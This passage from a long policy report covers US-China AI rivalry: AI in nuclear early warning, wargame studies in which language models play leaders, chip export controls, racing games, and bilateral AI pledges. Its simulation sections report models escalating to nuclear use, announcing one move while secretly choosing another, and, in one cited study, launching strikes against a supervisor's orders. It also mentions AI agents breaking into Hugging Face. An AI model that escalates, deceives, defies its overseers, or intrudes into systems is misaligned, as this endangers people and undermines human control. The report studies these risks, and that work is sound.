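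The consequences depend on which systems the agents affect. The Straits Times reported before the September 2026 summit that if the agents interfered with a nuclear command network, the other government might have only minutes to judge whether it was under attack. American and Chinese experts have proposed a hotline for such incidents. A call would let one side explain what happened before the other responded, though it could not prove that the explanation was true.

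### Do governments that feel secure take fewer risks?

How much damage these mechanisms could do depends on what governments let AI do. Horowitz argues that what governments allow depends on how well their trust in AI matches its performance, and on how sure they are that they could retaliate.

Horowitz argues that people first trust a new technology more than its abilities justify, and later trust it less than they should. During the early enthusiasm, a military might give warning duties to software that is not ready. After some failures, it might refuse a better system that could have caught a false alarm. Union generals in the American Civil War made the second mistake when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loaders were mature. Horowitz thinks the early period is more dangerous for nuclear stability, and that a little too much distrust may even be useful in early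 warning because it keeps people checking.

Horowitz also argues that governments afraid of losing their second-strike capability will take more risks with AI, while those confident in it gain little from automating their nuclear forces and could lose a great deal. He cites Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, and expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be similarly tempted.

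The United States broadly fits this pattern. It has the most secure nuclear forces of any country except perhaps Russia, and its 2022 nuclear policy promised to keep a human in the loop for any decision to use them. When it was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon also aims to include nuclear command and communications in a planned joint command network that uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information. The plan does not let AI launch weapons, but the people who decide whether to launch could receive information that AI has processed. American confidence in its nuclear forces seems to have done more to keep AI out of the launch decision than out of the information used to make it.

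Horowitz does not test the thesis on China, so I am inferring that it applies there. China has fewer warheads than the United States and has had more reason to doubt that enough would survive a first strike, so the thesis implies that it would take more risks with AI. The public record does not show this. AI Frontiers notes that none of the PLA's more than 9,000 published AI requests concerned nuclear decisions, but this is weak evidence because the PLA would be unlikely to publicize such a project. China stores most of its warheads away from their missiles, which is better evidence that it is not desperate to retaliate faster. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to build AI into nuclear command systems, but he names no Chinese system.

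China may come under more pressure to use fast pattern-recognition software. Its new early-warning system will eventually let it launch on warning, and a country that plans to do so has only minutes to tell a real attack from a false one. China could therefore take more risks with AI while making its second strike safer, which is not quite what Horowitz's thesis predicts.

China's political system could make its leaders more or less willing to automate control of their weapons. Horowitz thinks autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may want machines to replace some of the people between themselves and the weapons. AI Frontiers argues the opposite, that the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who alone has the authority to launch, would not share it with a machine. Both could be right, since Xi Jinping could keep the decision for himself while relying on software for much of his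 information about what was happening.

### What simulated crises have found

Researchers have also tested how language models behave in the role of leaders. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models each ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, but the four with safety training rarely or never used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

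#### Payne's games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He ran 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

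On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. If a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with a more violent one. Only the player whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

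At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and the rival could not tell them from deliberate moves. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose an already extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No player made a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

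Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that safety training restrains a model, but that this restraint can fail when defeat is near. He cannot rule out that other differences between the scenarios explain the result, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline.

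The scoring probably made the games more violent. The side that took the more violent action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and got nothing in return. These rules are a simpler explanation for the lack of concessions than those Payne suggests, which are that it might come from the models' training or from a belief that giving way would ruin their reputation.

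#### A larger test with milder results

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight American and Chinese models what a real country should do in 151 situations, half of them about escalation. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked each multiple-choice question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. The models recommended threats in 8 to 22 percent of these answers, depending on the model.

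These results look very different from Payne's, but some of the gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would have involved nuclear use. The scoring and the hostility that builds up over many turns could account for much of the rest.

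Jensen and colleagues also found the models inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. DeepSeek's model did this for 42 percent. An officer who asked only once would get one answer with a reason attached, and might never learn that a second attempt would have given different advice. Combined with automation bias, this inconsistency is a more practical worry than a model that consistently recommends nuclear use.

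#### Why this says little about governments

No government has put a language model in charge of a nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from simulations, where no lives are at stake. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models can reason about nuclear war without fear. The simulations also give models only a few pages of invented history, while a real leader has to deal with allies, voters or party rivals, and advisers who threaten to resign. Jensen and colleagues did not have human experts' answers to compare with the models', so their figures cannot show whether models are more warlike than people. A military would also give a model its own instructions and documents, which could greatly change the model's answers.

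The experiments are better evidence about models as advisers. They show that a model's advice can depend on a deadline, on which country it is advising, or on chance. In Jensen and colleagues' experiment, models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because the two countries have different nuclear doctrines.

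### Humans as the likelier cause

AI Frontiers argues that such experiments study the wrong danger. In its view, people would start any nuclear war, and AI would add to the pressure on them. The commentary argues that political leaders will not give up their most important decision, and that American law calls for a human in the loop. It adds that there is no record of a nuclear war to train a machine on, and that nobody has found a reliable way to stop an enemy from fooling such a system.

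Part of that pressure comes from the fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead in AI. The case for MAIM rests on the same fear. China has deterred the United States for years with a small fraction as many warheads, but few leaders would feel safe with the same fraction of a rival's AI capability. Leaders also struggle to know how capable a rival's AI is. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, even though spies can count both. An AI model's effect in battle is much harder to estimate, even for the side that owns it.

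Leaders may also misjudge whether AI favours attack or defence. Before 1914, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery gave the attacker a decisive advantage. This belief helped hurry Europe into a war in which the defender usually had the advantage. AI Frontiers argues that people hold a similar belief about AI today.

The argument is convincing about the launch decision but less so about everything that leads up to it. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, caught an error that would otherwise have reached the Soviet leadership as a report from its own officers. A president who would never ask a chatbot whether to fire might still start a war partly because of an alarm that software raised or a summary that it wrote.

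### What copied models would change

There is almost no direct evidence on how copying affects a crisis, so most of what follows is inference.

Just Security points out that companies that copy a model avoid the safety costs its developer paid, and Anthropic has warned that the copies may lack the original's safeguards. The closest evidence of how such a copy might behave in a crisis comes from Rivera and colleagues, who tested a version of GPT-4 without safety training. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, compared with at most 0.2 percent for the other models. That version also hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the lack of safety training may not explain the whole difference.

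Chinese models showed no clear pattern in the tests by Jensen and colleagues. DeepSeek's model and Z.AI's GLM chose nuclear options most often, and Washington accuses both companies of copying American models. But Baidu's ERNIE chose them least often, and Jensen and colleagues decline to attribute the results to the developers' nationality. A military that wants help planning attacks would also remove many refusals from any model it used, whether copied or not. Lost safeguards probably add less to the danger than how a military tests and uses the model.

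Copying could also lead both sides' systems to make the same mistakes. Suppose American and Chinese software each misreads one harmless event in 100 as an attack. Both would misread the same event only once in 10,000 times if their errors were unrelated, but once in 100 if they shared all their errors. When only one side misreads an event, the other can stay calm enough to explain itself.

So far, the models' choices seem to differ. Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs, and 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in their answers on escalation. Two models could still misread a satellite image in the same way, which this test did not cover. Matching a model against itself does not always lead to the same outcome either. In Payne's games, Claude against Claude reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished on the seventh, while GPT-5.2 against itself went 40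 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each matchup was played only once, and the scenarios were different.

#### Answers altered to spoil copying

A less obvious risk comes from the September 2026 advice of the NSA, CISA and FBI that companies alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security, the methods include making the reasoning shallower, varying the route to a correct answer, adding noise, and passing the request to a weaker model without saying so. The agencies advise companies to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not the suspected copier.

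A Chinese company could train a model on such answers, and the PLA could later adopt it, as it has adopted DeepSeek's models. No public evidence shows that this has happened. The listed methods do not include planting false facts, so the model would probably reason somewhat worse or less consistently than its users think. In Horowitz's terms, this would lower a system's performance without lowering confidence in it, which he considers the most dangerous condition.

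Chinese companies would find much of the damage. The agencies say the companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures, and they train and test their models further afterwards. The faults most likely to survive are those that appear only in unusual situations, such as a nuclear crisis, which ordinary tests seldom cover.

The advice is also public, so Chinese officers know that an American company may have tampered with the data their software was trained on. This might make them check its output more carefully, which would be good for stability. But if a Chinese warning or command system failed during a confrontation over Taiwan, they would have reason to suspect American sabotage and could more easily mistake an ordinary fault for the start of an attack. Refusing suspected copiers outright would carry less of this risk, because the copiers would at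 least know what had been withheld.

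## Whether denying access slows the competition or speeds it up

The United States withholds advanced chips and models from China to keep it behind. Critics say the policy instead helps China catch up, because it turns a commercial rivalry into an arms race and pushes China to build its own chips and models.

### Is it an arms race?

Political scientists use the term "arms race" more strictly than politicians do. Michael Wallace's 1979 definition requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more countries with roughly comparable capabilities, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. Wallace treated growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation as normal, and expected more than 10 percent in a race, sometimes 20 to 25. In classic cases, such as the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War, each side could also count the other's weapons.

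Paul Scharre (2021) concluded in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military AI fails these tests. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. AI systems are also hard to count, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" over who can put the technology to use. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that most scholars agree with him about AI as a whole but allow that the wider competition could include an arms race in military applications.

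Scharre's figures are old, and American spending has grown since. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, about 31 percent a year. But Wallace's thresholds apply to whole military budgets, and a small programme can double without causing strain. The 2021 request is also less than a sixth of the $5 billion estimated for 2020, so the totals depend heavily on what an analyst counts as AI.

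The request for fiscal 2027 looks much more like a race. The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the supply of forces under attack, four times what it sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists another $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Even if every drone counts as AI, the $53.6 billion and the $46 billion together make up less than 7 percent of the $1.5 trillion request.

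Congress has not provided most of this money. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains that most of the drone plan depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. The House committee's bill gives the autonomous warfare group $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and the Senate's gives it an additional $3 billion. On 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said reconciliation was no longer the plan because Republicans would not be able to pass a bill alone. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that he still hopes to reach $1.5 trillion by other means.

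China's military budget shows no comparable jump. Beijing announced a 7 percent increase for 2026, and annual growth has stayed between 7 and 8 percent since 2016, according to Newsbeast's *Η Κίνα προχωρά σε νέα αύξηση του αμυντικού προϋπολογισμού κατά 7%*. The Lowy Institute calculates that annual growth averaged 12.7 percent from 2001 to 2014, so any growth at the speed of an arms race would have come before modern AI.

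China's official defense budget leaves out a good deal of its military spending. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) puts the real total for 2024 at about $471 billion, compared with $1.3 trillion for the United States across the same categories. China now spends more than the United States on military equipment, according to a consultancy's study that CBS News reported in December 2026. None of these totals lists AI separately, and the best-known estimate of the PLA's AI spending, more than $1.6 billion a year, dates from 2020.

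Some evidence suggests a reciprocal build-up. Defense One reports that the Pentagon launched Replicator, the drone programme that the autonomous warfare group absorbed, in 2023 to counter China. But officials presenting the 2027 budget request pointed to Ukraine, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars speed up military AI by showing which systems work. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China. It calls the bill the largest regular defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, but puts it at 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

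Scharre's conclusion still holds for frontier models. Drones could become an exception, because both countries want large fleets, and each can estimate how many drones the other's factories produce and try to match that number.

### A race in four numbers

Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a country takes to protect itself make others less safe. Another political scientist, Charles Glaser, pointed out that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a mistake if the rival's response leaves the first country no better off, and chip controls can be judged by the same test.

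The table gives invented payoffs for a choice between holding back and racing. The first number in each cell is what the United States gets, the second is what China gets, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore races whatever China does, and China reasons the same way. Both end up with 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both held back, a situation game theorists call the Prisoner's Dilemma.

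Now suppose that racing against a rival who holds back is worth only 2 instead of 4. A country that expects restraint does better by holding back too, since mutual restraint is worth 3, and both countries prefer that outcome to any other. These are the Stag Hunt payoffs in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Racing is still the best response to racing, so each country's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better only if *p* is above one half.

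A solo lead could be worth 2 instead of 4 if rushing causes accidents. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers, under schedule pressure, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. A lead is also worth less if rivals soon gain the same capability. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that AI breakthroughs will spread quickly to America's rivals. It recommends that Washington turn discoveries into military and other capabilities faster, before the lead disappears, rather than hold back.

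*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models each country's choice as one between cooperation and sabotage. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the simplest version both countries choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Cooperation could become possible once the model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend. In the table's terms, those dangers lower the value of winning.

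Two countries can also face different games over different decisions. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats building nuclear weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma and, under a few assumptions, using them as a Stag Hunt. Washington and Beijing might likewise compete over drones while both prefer to keep AI agents out of each other's nuclear networks.

Chip controls lower what China gains from racing. In the first table, cutting China's payoff for racing against a racing rival from 1 to 0.5 would not change China's choice, because holding back would still give it 0. China would still race, but less effectively, which is what supporters of the controls want. In a Stag Hunt the same controls could do harm, because Beijing might take them as proof that the United States is racing and race in response.

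### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States introduced its controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China a modified chip, the H800, which met the limits because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The United States barred that chip too in October 2023.

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to much of the world in its AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted certain allies and small orders. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported Nvidia's statement that the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage". The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H800, in return for a 25 percent fee. Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* notes that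 critics saw this as a threat to national security.

Under the controls, Chinese companies could still rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy, a gap Anthropic wanted to close. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

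On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. An exporter now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers access through intermediaries, and chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence in most cases, whoever the customer is. The rule also repealed the Diffusion Rule.

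The limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek says the main training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At a similar speed, 750 chips would need five months for the same run, and V3 dates from 2024. The limit would therefore hinder the training of a frontier model. It would hardly affect military researchers who adapt existing models, since they need far fewer chips.

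A Chinese company could perhaps get around the rule by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, because the limit applies to each data centre or linked group. This would be workable for running finished models but awkward for training, in which chips constantly exchange data. The government will also judge licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so a lenient administration could approve many of them.

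American policy on China's access to AI chips is now inconsistent. Washington has approved the sale of H200s to China for a fee, but wants a licence before a Malaysian data centre rents a Chinese company computing power equivalent to a thousand of them. Each decision may have had its own domestic cause. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the November licensing rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, and that it appeared just as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Beijing might reasonably find it hard to tell whether these decisions are part of a long-term plan or a bargaining move.

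### How far behind China is

The shortest recent estimate comes from an opinion essay, The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (2026), which says that an American lead once thought to exceed a year has shrunk to two or three months. Others are much longer:

| Who gives the estimate | Lag | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief | 2–3 months | Frontier models |
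| UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months | Cyber skills of open-weight models, including Chinese ones |
| Pimpale | About 7 months | AI in general |
| President Trump | A year or more | The American lead overall |
| Anthropic | 12–24 months | One possible future in 2028 |

Anthropic's figure assumes tighter controls, so it does not contradict the others. Trump may have been boasting, or his advisers may have told him about models the public has not seen. Comparisons of released models leave out whatever American companies keep for internal use, and the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December were unreleased. The skill tested also matters, because Chinese models do better at coding than at abstract puzzles. The British institute's figure rests on the most careful testing of the five, but it covers only hacking.

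A lag measured in months can also shrink without the follower catching up in capability. Suppose the follower's best model can handle tasks half as long as the leader's best model can. If the leader takes 12 months to double the length of task its models can handle, the follower is 12 months behind. If progress speeds up and a doubling takes three months, the follower is only three months behind, even though its best model still handles tasks half as long as the leader's. This may explain some of the fall in the lag that the Cipher Brief essay describes.

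The measurements best fit a lag of roughly half a year for China's released models. This lag doesn't show how many copies each country can run. A country with several times as many chips has a large advantage even if its models are no better, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) judges that China is behind in both hardware and models.

### Did the controls cause the workarounds?

People who think denying access backfires point to Chinese distillation, cheaper models and domestically made chips. All three are useful to a company short of chips, but the company might have wanted them even without a shortage.

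Distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less computing power, so a chip shortage makes it more attractive. But xAI, which has plenty of American chips, has also admitted to some distillation, and Reuters found it in ordinary industrial use. The export controls probably increased distillation but were not its main cause.

The link is clearer for lighter models. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to limit the effect of the H800's slow connections, and they would have had little reason to do so if they could have bought the full-speed version. But American companies also work hard on efficiency to save money, and they can use any better method that a Chinese company publishes.

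The argument about domestic chips matters most in the long run. An essay on Longterm Wiki argues that the American policy is backfiring because pressure made China speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. But Beijing had made self-sufficiency national policy in 2015, seven years before the controls. The historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, holds that the controls significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking, according to *Fortune*. Both claims could be true, because the controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to choose Chinese chips, while limits on chipmaking machines made those chips harder to produce.

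### Two readings of the same gap

One view is that the controls preserved an American lead. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and some allegedly use smuggled ones, which they would not do if domestic chips were good enough. On this view, the lead also makes the competition safer. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, so a comfortable lead would lower the risk.

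The other reading is that the controls achieved little and did a good deal of harm. The Cipher Brief essay calls them increasingly ineffective and argues that they have not affected China's strengths in applying AI, such as its 54 percent share of the world's new industrial robots. History suggests political harm too. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They conclude that a rival will not consider an arrangement fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

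The small gap is weaker evidence for this second reading than it looks. Singh reports that former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claims DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to import. If he is right, these companies kept up by obtaining American chips rather than by doing without them. Their success would show that chips got past the controls, but not what tight controls could achieve.

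If China lost the quarter of its computing capacity that it rents abroad, and the rest doubled every year, it would be roughly five months behind where it would otherwise have been. If it rented a third, the delay would be about seven months. The doubling rate is hypothetical, and the actual delay would probably be shorter because the rule will not stop all renting. A delay of several months would still matter in hacking, but much less for drones.

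There is little evidence that the US chip export controls of October 2022 intensified the military rivalry. China's defence budget grew at about the same rate before and after they were imposed, though that budget would not include state spending on chip factories. Beijing's statements show that it resents the controls, but it has continued to meet American leaders. Overall, the controls seem to have delayed China by months rather than years and reinforced its existing push for self-sufficiency.

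The larger danger is what either government might do if peaceful means of slowing its rival seemed to be failing. RAND built a game called Breakwater to study this. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers initial observations and hypotheses from early plays about when players resort to cyberattacks or military force against a rival's AI industry, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they accept, and what steadies the competition. A game like this can reveal a chain of events that planners had missed, but it can't show how likely real governments are to follow it. In a RAND podcast, *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger traces much of the instability to expectations and "self-induced fears". If he is right, Washington could reduce the danger by explaining which chips it intends to withhold and for how long.

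### The February deadline as a test

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on chips rented abroad and others hardly use them. If the controls work, the developers that rely on rented chips should fall behind the others over the following year, with later releases or smaller improvements. If both groups keep their pace, analysts would need to find out why, since the cause could be domestic chips, smuggling or generous licensing.

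Chip prices would help distinguish these explanations. If banned Nvidia chips sell for far more in Shenzhen than in Texas, they are scarce, and Chinese chips are not good substitutes. If that premium fell while sales of Chinese chips rose, it would suggest that substitution is working. If those sales stayed flat, smuggling would be the likelier explanation. Companies could settle part of the question by disclosing which chips they used, but a company that had used smuggled chips would have good reason to lie.

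It is harder to establish whether the controls sped up China's chip industry, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without them. Researchers could compare the kinds of chips and machines that Washington restricted with similar kinds that it didn't. Chinese producers received state support for both, so if they gained ground faster in the restricted kinds after 2022, the controls probably helped them.

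## What the two governments have promised

The United States and China made promises to each other about AI at meetings in Lima in November 2024 and in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. Only the Lima meeting produced a rule about weapons that both governments put in writing, and it covers just the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said afterwards that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's account included the same point. The two leaders also agreed, more vaguely, that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner".

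The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons covers the decision to fire them but not the information behind it. American policy was already broader. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* quotes a 2022 American promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Software that detects missile launches helps inform that decision, so the United States would break its own policy if it let such software report an attack with nobody checking. Neither country would break the Lima statement by doing this, as long as a leader gave the final order.

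### A dialogue and an incident channel

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials had held one such meeting under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, but little came of it.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first meeting of the new dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both men mainly handle economic policy, so the dialogue is better suited to discussions of companies and their models than of weapons.

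Xi then met Trump in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts are nearly identical. The two countries would discuss risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange would take place "by" November in the White House text and "in" November in the Chinese State Council's.

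The two texts also use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said the leaders had agreed on that term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept writing "artificial intelligence". If the governments ever sign a joint text, either could later argue that a promise about SI did not apply to an ordinary drone, given what researchers usually mean by superintelligence.

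The Chinese foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them. CBS News reported that the ministry's one-page statement gave few details. At the same summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the American channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his words, and he described the understanding in three ways:

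- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The three versions set different rules. If a drone selected and destroyed a supply truck without human approval, the first version would forbid it because it is a military decision, while the other two would allow it because it is not a major operation.

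"Involved" is just as loose. It could describe an officer who approves each target, or one who watches the drones and steps in only if something looks wrong. It could also describe an officer who orders fifty drones to attack any tank they find in a ten-kilometre square over the next hour, and then leaves them unsupervised. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

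The Chinese account is much more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He did not mention weapons, and Xinhua presented this as something Xi called for, not as a commitment Trump had accepted. Rediff (2026), which sets the two accounts side by side, translates "safety risks" as "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, so the sentence could refer to faulty software, hostile hackers or both.

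No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. Beijing has called for human control over weapons since at least 2021, so it had little reason to object. But the understanding is so far only oral. An American finance official described it publicly, and China has not confirmed it in detail. It covers more than the Lima statement did but would be easier to deny.

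### Whether the talks and the channel exist

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that a second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. There appears to be no public confirmation that the two sides met. In early December, Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* reported that neither government had said whether the incident channel was operating. The day before that report, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for a hotline between the West and China for serious AI incidents.

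*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reported that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before their release. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the negotiations. They wanted to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one.

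For the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Neither government can warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would probably qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

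Those two thresholds are far apart. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the break-in didn't close any hospitals. A similar break-in at a Chinese company would require a call to Beijing under Triolo's trigger, but might not under Chan's. A low threshold would produce many calls about minor events, but it would also give officials on both sides some practice before a serious event.

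Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel should work better for accidents, because a government whose software has escaped usually wants the other side to know the escape was a mistake. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

### Declarations and votes in wider forums

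Both countries have also taken positions in larger meetings on military AI. The main series of summits is REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it accept measures such as testing their systems properly, training the people who use them, and keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, which is not binding, but China has not.

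The original version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that passage from the version it opened for endorsement in November 2023. A year later, Biden and Xi agreed to a narrower form of it.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
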